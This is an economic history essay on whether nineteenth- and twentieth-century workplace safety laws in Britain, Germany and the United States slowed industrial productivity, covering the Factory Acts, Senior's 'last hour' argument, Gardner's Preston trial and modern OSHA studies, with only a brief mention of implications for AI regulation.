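# Did workplace safety laws slow industrial productivity growth? Britain, Germany and the United States, and what the record implies for AI

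## The laws, and what productivity measures

Workplace safety laws limit working hours, set physical standards for factories and mines, and determine who pays for accidents. Britain began to pass them in earnest in the 1830s. Germany and the United States passed most of theirs later, and the most demanding American ones date from 1969 and 1970. Opponents of nearly every law predicted that it would cut output or shift trade to foreign rivals. Did the laws slow industrial productivity growth, roughly the rate at which industry increases its output from the same labour and equipment?

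The evidence shows no lasting slowdown in productivity growth from most of these laws, although the American rules of 1969 and after were accompanied by losses of output in some of the industries they covered. This record weakens the claim that safety requirements must severely and permanently slow the development of artificial intelligence, but it does not rule out some slowdown.

### Four kinds of law

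Limits on hours and on child labour came first. The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* applied to textile mills that ran on steam, water or other mechanical power. It barred anyone under eighteen from night work and from working more than twelve hours a day or sixty-nine a week. It banned children under nine from all mills except silk mills, and limited older children to nine hours a day and forty-eight a week. This lower limit covered children up to thirteen once it was fully in force. England did not require parents to register births until 1837 (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911, *A History of Factory Legislation*), so the Act relied on a surgeon's opinion that a child looked as strong as an ordinary nine-year-old.

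The Ten Hours Act of 1847 went further, limiting women and young people from thirteen to eighteen to ten hours on weekdays and eight on Saturdays, according to the historian John F. C. Harrison in *Ten Hours Act*. Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act* quotes a factory inspector, Cooke-Taylor, who said the limit was sixty-three hours a week from July 1847 and fifty-eight from May 1848. None of these Acts set hours for adult men, but they tended to limit men's hours anyway, because a mill could hardly run without its women and children. Milner Gibson, a member of Parliament, told the Commons in 1844 that a ten-hour limit on women and the young was in fact a ten-hour limit on the engines.

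Physical standards concern the building and the machines. Under the Factory Act of 1844, Hutchins and Harrison report, mill owners had to fence fly-wheels, the moving parts of steam engines, hoists near which children worked or passed, and all the gearing that carried power through the mill. The act also banned having women or children clean machines in motion. Massachusetts borrowed heavily from the British legislation for its 1877 factory act, according to the Department of Labor's history of the state laws, and added requirements for ventilation, partitions around elevators, and fire exits. Such standards require employers to buy equipment, and perhaps to run or clean machines more slowly, but do not change the length of the working day.

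Rules on who pays for accidents let the employer decide hours and machinery but change how much an injury costs him. *Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) describes two versions that Germany tried within thirteen years. A law of 1871 made railways liable for accidents without proof of fault. In mines, quarries and factories, the worker still had to prove that the owner had caused the accident, which few workers had the money or schooling to do. Under the law of 1884, fault no longer mattered. Firms in related industries had to join a mutual insurance association that paid fixed benefits: two-thirds of former earnings for a permanently disabled worker, and a fifth of a dead worker's earnings for his widow until she remarried. In exchange, workers lost the right to sue. Guinnane and Streb borrow the economist Martin Weitzman's distinction between putting a price on accidents,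 which lets each firm decide how many are worth preventing, and requiring safe practices by rule.

American states adopted the same idea under the name of workers' compensation. MacLaury, in *Government Regulation of Workers' Safety and Health, 1877-1917*, counts it among the innovations of the reformers active after 1900. By January 1913, Boyd (1913), a lawyer who chaired Ohio's liability commission, could print the German, English and American statutes side by side.

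Safety laws have little effect unless someone checks compliance, and for three decades in Britain almost nobody did. An Act of 1802 told magistrates to appoint visitors to the mills, but Parliament conceded in the preamble to the 1833 inspection clause that this had failed and that mill owners had evaded the law. Parliament had also tried paying informers half the fine. But outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could inform, and Hutchins and Harrison doubt that five or ten pounds outweighed the near-certainty of dismissal. Many adult spinners also hired child assistants themselves, which gave them another reason not to inform.

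The proposal for government inspectors came from manufacturers, chiefly those who wanted to cut their competitors' hours to match their own. The 1833 Act created four inspectors, who could enter any working mill by day or night and question people on oath. They could not cover 4,000 mills, and UK Parliament's account of the Act describes widespread evasion in its early years.

Similar delays occurred elsewhere. The UK Parliament's *Mines and Collieries Act 1842* merely let a minister appoint someone to visit mines if he saw fit; an Act of 1850 introduced inspectors with defined powers, under Home Office supervision, according to UK Parliament's *Coal mines*. Massachusetts gave the work to state detectives in 1877, got poor results, and appointed proper factory inspectors in 1879. Missouri left inspection mostly to its towns in 1891, and few of them attempted it. By contrast, the US Coal Act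 of 1969 required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and a fine for every violation, according to *1969*, from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The date of a law can therefore be a poor guide to when it began to affect output. A study that compares productivity just before and just after a law may be comparing two periods in which employers did much the same thing.

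### One Act, two mechanisms

Legislatures often limited working hours and required machine guards at the same time. The Act of 1844, which UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* calls in effect Britain's first health and safety act, extended the twelve-hour limit to women and required owners to fence machinery. Inspectors had warned that the customary dress of women and girls made them especially likely to get caught in the machinery, and Hutchins and Harrison think this probably helped bring women's working conditions to the government's attention. The US Supreme Court linked hours and safety in another way when it upheld hours laws for women as health measures in *Muller v. Oregon* (1908).

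Limits on hours and requirements for machine guards affect productivity differently. An hours law reduces working time, so output per day may fall, but output per hour can rise if rested workers make fewer mistakes or the owner runs the machines faster. A guard doesn't reduce working time, so if it slows the work, output per hour falls. Evidence that shorter hours cost British mills little would therefore not show that guards cost them little. Where one Act both limited hours and required guards, a later change in output does not show which provision caused it.

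Germany comes closest to separating these effects from those of accident insurance, because Chancellor Otto von Bismarck opposed new worker protection while he built up compulsory insurance. Ayaß (2002), in *Bismarck und der Arbeiterschutz*, shows that Bismarck blocked the expansion of rules on both hazards and working time. The 1853 limits on young people's work stayed unchanged until 1891, after Bismarck had left office. Ayaß also recounts that in July 1877 a factory inspector visited two paper mills that Bismarck owned and objected to unguarded machine parts, an uncovered circular saw and a danger of explosion in the gas plant. Bismarck demanded to see the inspector's service instructions the same day. The separation is still imperfect, because the insurance associations of 1884 could issue their own safety rules and fine firms that ignored them.

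In the United States, states passed factory laws at different times, so economists can compare places with and without a law in the same year. Massachusetts passed a ten-hour law for women in 1874 and a factory safety act in 1877. By 1897, fourteen states had factory acts, and ten of those states let inspectors order guards on machines.

### A timeline

| Year | Law | What was new |
|---|---|---|
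| 1833 | British Factory Act | Government inspectors with a right to enter textile mills |
| 1842 | First British Mines Act | No women, girls or boys under ten underground; later Acts added inspectors (1850), stronger safety rules (1860) and certified managers (1872) |
| 1844 | British Factory Act | Compulsory fencing of machinery; women under the twelve-hour limit |
| 1847 | British Ten Hours Act | A ten-hour weekday for women and young people in textile mills |
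| 1871 | German liability law | Employer's duty to pay for accidents, without proof of fault on railways only |
| 1877 | Massachusetts factory act | First American factory safety and health law |
| 1884 | German accident insurance | Compulsory insurance with fixed benefits, whoever was at fault |
| 1911 onward | American workers' compensation laws | The same principle, state by state |
| 1969 | US Coal Act | Frequent federal inspections, mandatory fines, and health standards as well as safety standards |
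| 1971 | OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, begins work | Federal standards and inspection across most private industry |

### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, or by the number of workers where nobody recorded hours. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a weighted index of inputs: labour, capital such as buildings and machines, and, in fuller versions, materials, energy and bought-in services.

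Labour productivity can rise without a rise in TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day with shovels. Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers. Bob's labour productivity is half a mile per worker, five times Alice's tenth of a mile, but their TFP is equal because both firms use inputs worth ten workers to dig a mile. If Alice bought an excavator like Bob's and cut her crew to two, her labour productivity would rise fivefold and her TFP would not change. Carlos has the same size crew and the same kind of excavator as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day. His firm's labour productivity and TFP are both 50% higher than Bob's, perhaps because of better management or more skilled drivers.

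Economists apply the same logic to whole industries through growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into a part due to more inputs and a remainder. The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, gives the basic equation:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

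The shares are the fractions of total cost that go to each input. Suppose output grows by 5 per cent in a year, capital by 6 and hours by 1.5, and capital's share is a third. More capital accounts for 2 points of the growth and more labour for 1, which leaves TFP growth of 2 per cent. Labour productivity grew by 3.5 per cent (5 minus 1.5), which is 1.5 points more than TFP because each worker had more equipment. A safety law that pushed mill owners to replace workers with machines could raise labour productivity while TFP stayed the same or fell.

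The remainder is reliable only to the extent that the assumptions in Solow's equation hold, namely that markets are perfectly competitive and that doubling every input doubles output. It also includes whatever the statistician fails to measure, along with real improvements in technique. When TFP growth drops after a new law, the law is therefore only one of several possible causes.

The effects of older laws are also harder to measure, because the Bureau began measuring labour productivity only during the Second World War and TFP only in 1983. Historians have to reconstruct the figures for Victorian mills, and the results depend on whether they divide output by workers or by hours. If weekly output had fallen by 10 per cent when the working week was cut from sixty-nine hours to fifty-eight, a reduction of 16 per cent, output per worker would have fallen by 10 per cent but output per hour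 would have risen by about 7 per cent, so both sides of the argument could cite a correct figure.

### Injuries and the output statistics

Neither measure counts injuries, because output means goods and services, and inputs mean labour, capital and purchases. Accidents can still affect the figures. The Bureau counts machine downtime as hours worked, so an accident that stops the line lowers output per hour, and some of the benefit of a guard that prevents the accident is therefore measured. Paid leave does not count as hours worked, so when an injured worker stays at home, the calculation leaves out both the worker's hours and whatever the worker would have made.

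Suppose a law requires Bob to fit his excavator with a guard that costs as much as half a worker and slows digging by 2 per cent. His labour productivity falls by 2 per cent, but his TFP falls by nearly 7 per cent, because he now digs 0.98 miles with inputs worth ten and a half workers. If the guard also saves one of the crew from losing a leg, neither figure changes, except through any stoppage it prevents.

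Productivity figures leave out workers' deaths, a considerable omission in the industries that legislators cared about most. By 1870, mining accidents in Britain were still killing more than a thousand people a year, according to UK Parliament, but none of those deaths would have counted in a calculation of tons of coal per miner. If a law had halved the deaths and reduced output by a net 1 per cent, with the same miners working the same hours, the productivity figures would have shown only the 1 per cent loss.

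## The claim that safety laws slow growth, premise by premise

A law that costs an industry 1 per cent of its output does not necessarily slow its growth. If output is 1 per cent lower in every later year but rises as fast as before, growth slowed only while the law was taking effect. The claim that safety laws slow growth therefore requires more than proof that they cost something. It has five premises:

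1. The law changed what employers did.
2. Compliance raised the inputs needed per unit of output.
3. Gains from the law, such as fewer stoppages and lower staff turnover, did not cancel that cost.
4. The loss recurred year after year.
5. Invention slowed.

### Evidence for and against each premise

Premise 1 holds if employers subject to the law changed their hours, machines or methods while similar employers elsewhere did not. It fails if they ignored the law or already met its terms. Inspectors began enforcing the British Act of 1833 only after the factory census of 1835, according to *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), so enforcement cannot explain any change in the mills' workforce between the returns of 1833 and 1835. Fishback (2006) shows in *The Irony of Reform* that Tennessee and West Virginia authorized officials to inspect factories but had no regular inspectors.

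Firms may spend heavily on safety for reasons other than the law. In *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity* (1984), the economist Wayne Gray studied American safety rules together with those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Fines in the 1970s were so small compared with what firms spent on compliance that Gray thought firms must have had other reasons for most of the spending.

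The usual evidence on premise 2 comes from firms' accounts and surveys. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang used data on occupations and tasks to estimate that compliance work took up 1.34 per cent of the average firm's wage bill between 2002 and 2014. The estimate covers all regulation but includes only labour costs. Surveys can also miss managers' time and the cost of designing a new process, as Gray and Shadbegian (1994) point out in *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation and Plant-Level Productivity*. They can also overstate costs, because firms may report spending that they would have made anyway.

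A law limiting working hours raises inputs per unit in a less obvious way. A mill owner who runs his engine for ten hours instead of twelve still pays for the same building and spindles. Unless the machines run faster or stop less often, each yard of cloth takes more capital, even if it takes no more labour.

Premise 3 fails if firms subject to the law do at least as well as similar firms outside it, once they have paid for compliance. The cleanest comparisons come from inspections assigned by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces and injury costs by 26 per cent, with no sign of lower sales, employment or survival.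 Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises the same team's later study of 13,251 workplaces in a federal lottery. Inspected workplaces had about 4 per cent fewer serious injuries, an estimate just short of statistical significance, and no significant change in business outcomes.

These trials are limited evidence against premise 3. They measured sales and survival rather than productivity. More importantly, the workplaces that weren't inspected had to meet the same safety standards as those that were, so the trials measure the effect of an extra inspection, not the effect of the standards themselves.

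Economists tend to doubt that gains could cancel the whole cost of a safety law, because a firm that could profit from a safer method should have adopted it without one. Gray and Shadbegian note that gains could cancel the whole cost only if firms had been making mistakes. One possibility is X-inefficiency, in which managers and workers don't do their best until something outside the firm forces them to. Gains could still offset part of the cost if firms had made no such mistake, since a guard can prevent some stoppages and still cost more than it saves.

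Testing premise 4 takes many years of data, because regulated firms may fall behind and then catch up, in which case the loss was an adjustment cost. Fullenbaum and Richards (2020), in *The Impact of Regulatory Growth on Operating Costs*, found that costs per unit of output in American industries rose with the current year's regulations and with those of four to five years earlier. They attribute this to firms paying most when a rule passes and when its compliance date arrives. *OSHA, EPA regulations, and productivity in U.S. manufacturing industries*, which repeated Gray's test, found smaller or less significant effects in later periods. Both results suggest that much of the cost comes early, although neither shows that it disappears.

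Premise 5 is the hardest to test, because an invention that nobody made leaves no record. Researchers can count patents and new plants, and record when firms adopted new machines. Gray and Shadbegian give two reasons to expect harm from pollution rules: new plants usually face stricter rules than old ones, and regulators tend to write rules around existing technology. But a costly rule can also prompt inventions that make it cheaper to obey (induced innovation). Confirming premise 5 therefore requires showing that useful invention fell overall, not just that firms dropped some lines of research.

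### Level effects and growth effects

In *On the mechanics of economic development*, the economist Robert Lucas distinguishes level effects, which raise or lower an economy's growth path without altering its slope, from growth effects, which alter the slope. He complains that even sophisticated writers confuse the two. His example is the removal of a barrier that had cut output by 5 per cent, which he calls an enormous effect. Spread over ten years, the gain adds only half a percentage point a year to growth, and then the boost ends. By the same arithmetic, a law that lowered output by 5 per cent over ten years would slow growth by about half a percentage point a year, and growth would then return to its earlier rate.

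If a law changed what employers did, raised their costs and brought too few gains to cover them (premises 1 to 3), it lowered the level of productivity. If the loss didn't recur, productivity returned to its old path once firms had adjusted. If it did recur (premise 4), productivity stayed below the old path but rose just as fast, because a guard that slows a machine by 2 per cent this year slows it by the same 2 per cent next year.

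A safety law normally has a lasting effect on growth only if it slows invention (premise 5). Even a law that costs little to obey could do this by discouraging research. Growth can also slow if the legislature keeps adding rules, since each year then brings a new loss on top of the old ones, but this effect ends when the legislature stops adding them.

The model Lucas describes assumes that better technology arrives at a fixed rate from outside the economy, so nearly every policy can change the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. In models where firms decide how much to invest in new methods, regulation can reduce growth indefinitely. The choice of model greatly affects the estimates. Dawson and Seater, whose work Purdue University (2015) summarises, measured regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations and concluded that American GDP in 2011 would have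 been $53.9 trillion, instead of $15.1 trillion, if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level.

That gap amounts to about two percentage points of growth a year for 62 years. Compliance costs alone could explain it only if firms used almost three-quarters of their inputs to follow rules, so nearly all of it has to come from lost investment and invention. A page count is weak evidence of such losses because it covers every kind of federal rule and gives only one figure a year for the whole country, over decades when many other things also changed.

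### How compliance lowers measured productivity

In Gray's simplest model, a rule doesn't change the firm's methods but makes it use extra inputs. The statistics count a safety officer's hours together with a machinist's, so measured TFP falls even though the machinist is as productive as before.

Suppose a firm uses a fraction *c* of some input for compliance. Only 1 − *c* of that input goes into production, so the statistics overstate the productive input by about *c*, as long as *c* is small. Multiplying each overstatement by the input's share of total cost, *a*, and adding up the results gives the error:

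true TFP − measured TFP ≈ *a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + … (one term for each input)

Suppose labour is 25 per cent of a factory's costs and 2 per cent of that labour goes to compliance. Capital is another 25 per cent, of which 4 per cent goes to compliance. Materials make up the other half, and the rule doesn't affect them. The shortfall in measured TFP is (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5 per cent. If compliance instead took only Trebbi and Zhang's 1.34 per cent of the wage bill, measured TFP in this factory would fall by about 0.3 per cent.

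Growth falls only while the compliance share is rising. If the factory phases in the rule over five years, its measured growth is 0.3 percentage points lower in each of those years and recovers fully in the sixth. An economist with data for only those five years couldn't distinguish this from a permanent 0.3-point reduction in growth. The table shows how the two cases diverge over a longer period for a factory whose productivity would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year.

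| Years since the rule began | Shortfall from a one-time loss, phased in over five years | Shortfall from a permanent 0.3-point drag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 13.7% |

For compliance costs alone to cause the permanent drag on productivity growth, their share of the factory's total costs would have to rise by 0.3 percentage points every year, adding up to about 15 percentage points after 50 years.

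### Losses beyond the compliance bill

The formula leaves out any harm to production itself. In the earlier example, the guard on Bob's excavator lowered his TFP by nearly 7 per cent. The formula accounts for just under 5 points of that, because the guard cost as much as half a worker. The rest came from slower digging, which wouldn't appear in a survey of his safety spending.

Gray describes three such losses. A rule can constrain the choice of method, and he notes that OSHA and EPA standards often specified the control technique. This loss lasts as long as the rule does, or until someone finds a better method that complies. Firms can also lose output temporarily while they change their procedures. And firms that can't predict the next rule may put off investing in new methods. This uncertainty is the most plausible of the three as a cause of slower growth, although a delay of a few years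 still has only a level effect.

Gray also proposed a way to detect these losses. If compliance merely distorts the measurement, measured productivity should fall by 1 per cent in an industry whose compliance costs rise by 1 per cent of total cost, relative to an industry whose compliance costs don't change. The regression coefficient would then be −1. A coefficient of −2 would mean that each dollar of compliance came with another dollar of lost production. A coefficient between −1 and zero could mean that the rule brought some benefits, or that the cost data are poor, since random errors in those data push the coefficient towards zero.

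Gray and Shadbegian applied this test to pollution control at 117 paper mills, 101 oil refineries and 51 steel mills from 1979 to 1990. When they compared plants with one another, an extra dollar of pollution control costs was associated with $1.74 of lost productivity in paper, $1.35 in oil and $3.28 in steel. These figures suggest losses beyond the spending itself, but they are so imprecise that the true figure could be $1 in all three industries. When they followed the same plants over time, the estimates were generally smaller and not statistically significant.

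*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, by Greenstone, List and Syverson, used a much larger sample of nearly 1.2 million plant observations. It linked stricter air-quality rules to TFP about 2.6 per cent lower at the polluting plants that survived, a fairly large effect on the level of productivity. Because the rules concerned clean air rather than safety, the result shows that a physical standard can measurably lower productivity, but not that machine guards did.

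### Three traps in testing the claim

**Laws that follow disasters or existing practice.** Legislatures often act after employers have begun to change. Fishback reports that New York's Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire was one of the accidents that led states to amend their factory laws. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, Congress introduced federal mine inspection in 1941, after six explosions in 1940 had killed 276 men. A disaster can itself make employers more careful. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, found that in the second year after a mine disaster, productivity fell by 11 per cent at mines in the same state and accident rates fell by 18 to 80 per cent. If a new law had passed between the disaster and that second year, anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison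 would have attributed the whole 11 per cent fall to the law.

The opposite error arises when leading firms comply before the law requires it. Aldrich writes that American railways began fitting freight cars with air brakes and automatic couplers after 1888 because the equipment raised productivity as well as safety. Congress did not require the equipment until 1893, so a study that began that year would miss some of the cost and some of the gain.

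Large employers could even benefit from a law that required what they already did, because their smaller rivals would have to pay to catch up. Fishback finds evidence consistent with this in manufacturing, where states with larger factories regulated earlier. But the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that reformers imposed the laws on big firms. In coal mining, large operators mostly worked to limit the rules and weaken their enforcement.

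**Inspectors focus on workplaces with problems.** Many OSHA inspections follow a recent accident or complaint. For this reason, *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014), the plan for the federal lottery study, warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate. Gray found that OSHA and the EPA also concentrated on the industries with the worst records. If bad management causes both accidents and low productivity, heavily inspected firms will be less productive even if inspections don't reduce their productivity.

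Choosing plants at random for inspection solves this problem, but Victorian inspectors did not do so. The next best approach is to control for each plant's earlier productivity. When Gray and Shadbegian controlled for productivity five years earlier, the apparent cost of pollution control fell by about an eighth in paper and a quarter in oil and steel. Lasting differences in productivity between plants therefore seem to explain some of the link, but not most of it.

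**Other shocks in the same years.** During OSHA's first decade, energy prices also rose, the economy went through a severe recession, and investment and research fell. Gray remarks that economists have blamed the productivity slowdown on almost every change that coincided with it. The economist Michael Darby argued that the slowdown was an illusion created by imposing and later removing price controls.

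Comparing heavily regulated industries with lightly regulated ones removes the effect of any shock that hit them all equally, but not of one that hit the most regulated industries hardest. Higher energy prices probably did so, because industries that burn a lot of fuel also tend to pollute, and so face more rules. Robert Crandall found a strong link between spending on pollution equipment and poor productivity, but it disappeared once he controlled for each industry's energy use. Gray ran a similar check on his own results, and the link between OSHA inspections and slower productivity growth remained.

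## Limits on hours and child labour in British textile mills

Opponents of a ten-hour day assumed that a mill's output would fall in proportion to its hours. Output would fall by less than that if people or machines worked faster in the shorter day.

### Senior's last hour

In 1837 the Oxford economist Nassau Senior argued in *Letters on the Factory Act* that a ten-hour day would ruin the cotton industry. He wrote from Manchester, where mill owners had supplied most of his information. His example was a mill with £100,000 of capital, of which £80,000 was in the building and machinery and £20,000 was for raw materials and wages. The mill sold goods worth £115,000 a year, a gross profit of 15 per cent.

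The law then allowed twelve hours of work on weekdays and nine on Saturdays, an average of eleven and a half hours, or twenty-three half-hours, a day. Senior divided the year's sales equally among the half-hours, assigning £5,000 to each. By his calculation, the first twenty replaced the £100,000 of capital, the twenty-first paid for the deterioration of the mill and machinery, and only the last two produced the £10,000 net profit. He concluded that cutting the day by one hour would eliminate the net profit, and that cutting it by an hour and a half would also leave nothing to pay for the deterioration.

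Senior's mistake was to assume that shorter hours would reduce sales but not costs. A mill that stops earlier also spins less cotton, burns less coal and pays for fewer hours of work. Karl Marx made this objection in *Capital* (reproduced online by Bibliomania). J. Bradford DeLong's *Senior's 'last hour'* (2018) likewise traces the mistake to Senior's failure to see that shorter hours need less working capital.

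Senior's own figures show how much the mistake matters. He says the mill turns over its £20,000 of working capital in a little more than two months. That is about five times a year, so the owner spends about £100,000 a year on materials and wages. The table compares Senior's calculation for a ten-hour day with one in which this spending falls in proportion to hours.

| | 11½ hours | 10 hours, Senior's reckoning | 10 hours, spending falls with hours |
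|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £87,000 |
| Deterioration of mill and machinery | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | −£5,000 | £8,000 |

The owner loses a fifth of his profit instead of all of it. He would lose more if he paid the same daily wage for the shorter day. If wages made up a third of the £100,000, his profit would then fall sharply, to about £3,700.

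Senior made the same mistake about lengthening the working day. He thought a thirteen-hour day would more than double the net profit and require only £2,600 more working capital. But the mill would turn over that £2,600 five times a year, so the owner would spend £13,000 to make another £15,000 worth of goods. His profit would rise by only about a fifth.

The error also affects the forecast that worried Senior most, that Britain would lose the foreign markets that took three-quarters of its output. He passed on an estimate by the leading fine spinners that a ten-hour day would raise prices by 16 per cent. In Senior's example, the owner would need to raise prices by 15 per cent to restore his profit if none of his costs fell. He would need a rise of only 2 per cent if spending on materials and wages fell with hours, or about 6 per cent if spending on materials fell but daily wages stayed the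 same.

### What an idle mill costs

Part of Senior's argument holds, because buildings and machines cost the owner money even when they stand idle. One manufacturer, Mr Ashworth, told Senior that a labourer who lays down his spade idles capital worth eighteen pence, while a worker who leaves the mill idles capital worth £100. Leonard Horner, the factory inspector for the Manchester district, disputed much else in Senior's letters but agreed that every minute the machinery stood idle, beyond the time needed for repairs, was a dead loss.

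Marx overstated his case when he replied that the cost of machinery would fall in proportion to the hours. A machine that runs less wears less, but Senior noted that new inventions made even the best machinery obsolete within eight or nine years, and a machine goes out of date just as fast when idle. If machines ran at the same speed for ten hours a day instead of eleven and a half, making the same amount of cloth would take 15 per cent more machinery. Senior also expected owners to put a growing share of their capital into machines, which would make idle hours more expensive.

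Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act a decade after Senior's forecast and, as DeLong notes, the cotton industry did not go bankrupt. The number of spindles in British factories rose from 25.6 million in 1850 to 33.5 million in 1856, according to official returns that Marx quotes. This growth refutes Senior's forecast but doesn't rule out a smaller loss, since the industry might have grown faster without the Act.

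### The Preston trial and Horner's forecast

When Parliament debated a shorter working day in 1844, the mill owners almost unanimously said that their overseers already kept workers from wasting time, and that it was absurd to expect much from closer attention unless the machines ran faster. Robert Gardner tested this at his two large mills in Preston, where he cut the working day from twelve hours to eleven on 20 April 1844. Marx reports that after about a year Gardner was getting the same output at the same cost, and his workers as a whole were earning as much as before. Output per hour had therefore risen by about 9 per cent.

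In the spinning and carding rooms, the machines also ran 2 per cent faster, which accounts for some of the gain. The weaving rooms provide a cleaner test because only the hours changed there. The weavers earned an average of 10s. 1½d. a week from January to April and 10s. 3½d. from then until the end of June. If Gardner paid them by the piece at unchanged rates, as Marx's reading requires, they were producing about 11 per cent more per hour. Marx put this down entirely to steadier work and less wasted time.

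The weaving figures compare only ten weeks of the shorter day with a darker part of the year. Gardner had also chosen to run the trial, and his workers had good reason to make it succeed while Parliament was debating their hours. Another Preston firm, Horrocks and Jacson, had similar success, according to Marx. But results from cutting the day from twelve hours to eleven can't show what would happen at ten.

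In 1845, Horner didn't believe that a mill could produce as much in eleven hours as in twelve. He reasoned that an active owner would already have found the highest speed his machines and workers could sustain, since anything faster caused breakages and bad work. Workers on piece rates would already be working as hard as they could. But the highest sustainable speed depends on the length of the day, because a pace that exhausts a spinner over twelve hours may be tolerable over ten.

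Ten years later, by Marx's account, Horner cited his forecast as proof that he had badly underestimated both the machinery and the workers. He had been at least as pessimistic in 1837, when he agreed with Senior that a ten-hour day in cotton mills would have "the most fatal consequences". Horner enforced the laws he was judging, which may have inclined him to think well of them, but he also had to admit that he had been wrong.

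### Were the machines getting faster anyway?

Marx thought that the Acts had caused the rise in output per hour. He argued that people could work harder in a shorter day. Owners who had lost hours also had to watch their costs more closely, in his view, so they bought better machines, ran them faster and gave each worker more of them to mind. He quotes a claim from the period that shorter hours had "without any doubt" prompted the improvements in machinery.

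Spindle speeds are consistent with this. Between 1839 and 1862 the throstle, a frame for coarser yarn, sped up from 4,500 to 5,000 revolutions a minute, and the mule, which could spin finer yarn, from 5,000 to 6,000. When the weekly limit fell from sixty-nine hours to fifty-eight, a spindle had to produce 19 per cent more per hour to maintain its weekly output. The mule's speed rose by 20 per cent, roughly enough to make up the lost time, but the throstle's rose by only 11 per cent.

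Machines had been getting faster long before 1847, which is a problem for Marx's argument. Marx himself quotes figures that Lord Ashley, who led the campaign for a ten-hour day, gave the Commons in 1844. Power looms made 60 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute in 1819 and 140 in 1842, an increase of nearly 4 per cent a year. A spinner's pair of mules made 4,400 stretches of yarn a day in 1832 and 4,800 in 1844, or about 0.7 per cent more each year. Mule spindle speeds rose by about 0.8 per cent a year between 1839 and 1862, hardly faster than that earlier rate for mules.

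This comparison is rough because stretches and revolutions measure different things, and the years from 1832 to 1844 already had a twelve-hour limit. A long average could also hide a burst of improvement just after 1847. Marx mentions small alterations that had raised the speed of self-acting mules by a fifth about ten years before he wrote. That would put the alterations in the 1850s, when his theory would predict them.

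Other improvements are harder to credit to the Acts. The engineer James Nasmyth told Horner in 1852 that steam engines were doing at least 50 per cent more work for the same weight of machinery, thanks to better engines and boilers. Engine builders also sold to mines, railways and shipowners, so they had reasons to improve their engines whatever hours the mills worked. By his 1837 tour, Senior had found the self-acting mule in many of the leading factories, and several inventions so new that no other mill had copied them.

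The figures support a weaker claim than Marx's. Faster machines were already becoming available, and shorter hours gave owners one more reason to use them. Some of the gain may have come from harder work. Ashley said a spinner following a pair of mules walked eight miles a day in 1815 and twenty or more in 1832. Productivity statistics count hours but not effort, so someone who does twelve hours' work in ten appears more productive even if she is just as tired at the end of the day.

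### Output per hour and output per worker

The US census of 1880 recorded the working day at thousands of establishments, which allows a broader estimate than Gardner's trial. *Productivity in Manufacturing and the Length of the Working Day* (Atack, Bateman and Margo, 2000) compared about 7,300 of them to estimate how daily output (sales minus the cost of raw materials) varied with daily hours, holding labour, capital, days of operation, industry and state constant.

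The effect of working hours on output can be expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a 1 per cent change in hours. Senior in effect assumed an elasticity of one, while Gardner's result implies one of about zero. Atack and colleagues estimate 0.28 or 0.29 in their regressions but give about 0.24 in their discussion. At 0.28, an establishment that cut its day from ten hours to nine would lose about 3 per cent of its daily output, but its output per hour would rise by about 8 per cent.

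The next table applies each assumption to the British cut from sixty-nine hours a week to fifty-eight, with the same workers and machines.

| How output responds to hours | Weekly output per worker | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| In full proportion, as Senior assumed | −16% | No change |
| As in the 1880 census (0.28) | −5% | +13% |
| Not at all, as in Gardner's mills | No change | +19% |

In the middle case, output per machine falls by 5 per cent, as does output per worker. This is the loss from idle capital that Senior described, but it is less than a third of the size he assumed.

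The American figure may understate the cost of a cut imposed by law. Atack and colleagues found little sign that state hours laws had any effect, so the employers in their sample had mostly chosen their own hours, and those who would lose least from a short day were the most likely to adopt one. The sample also covers manufacturing in general rather than textiles alone. However, the effect of hours did not vary noticeably with an establishment's capital, so cotton mills, where machines set the pace, may not be a special case.

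Lower wages made up for much of the employer's loss. At a ten-hour day, a 10 per cent cut in hours was associated with annual wages about 3.7 per cent lower, and the saving roughly matched the value of the lost output. Atack and colleagues concluded that ten hours was about the most profitable day for a typical American employer in 1880. If twelve hours had been the most profitable day for British mills in 1844, cutting the first hour would have cost Gardner little, because profit changes slowly near its peak, but each further hour cut would have cost him more.

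### Did the Acts reduce child labour?

The 1833 Act limited children's hours and allowed mills to employ those under thirteen only if they attended school. The economist Clark Nardinelli treated these conditions as an implicit tax on child labour, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*. In the inspectors' returns, the number of children under thirteen in textile mills fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent. Enforcement began after the 1835 count, so the Act could have caused this fall.

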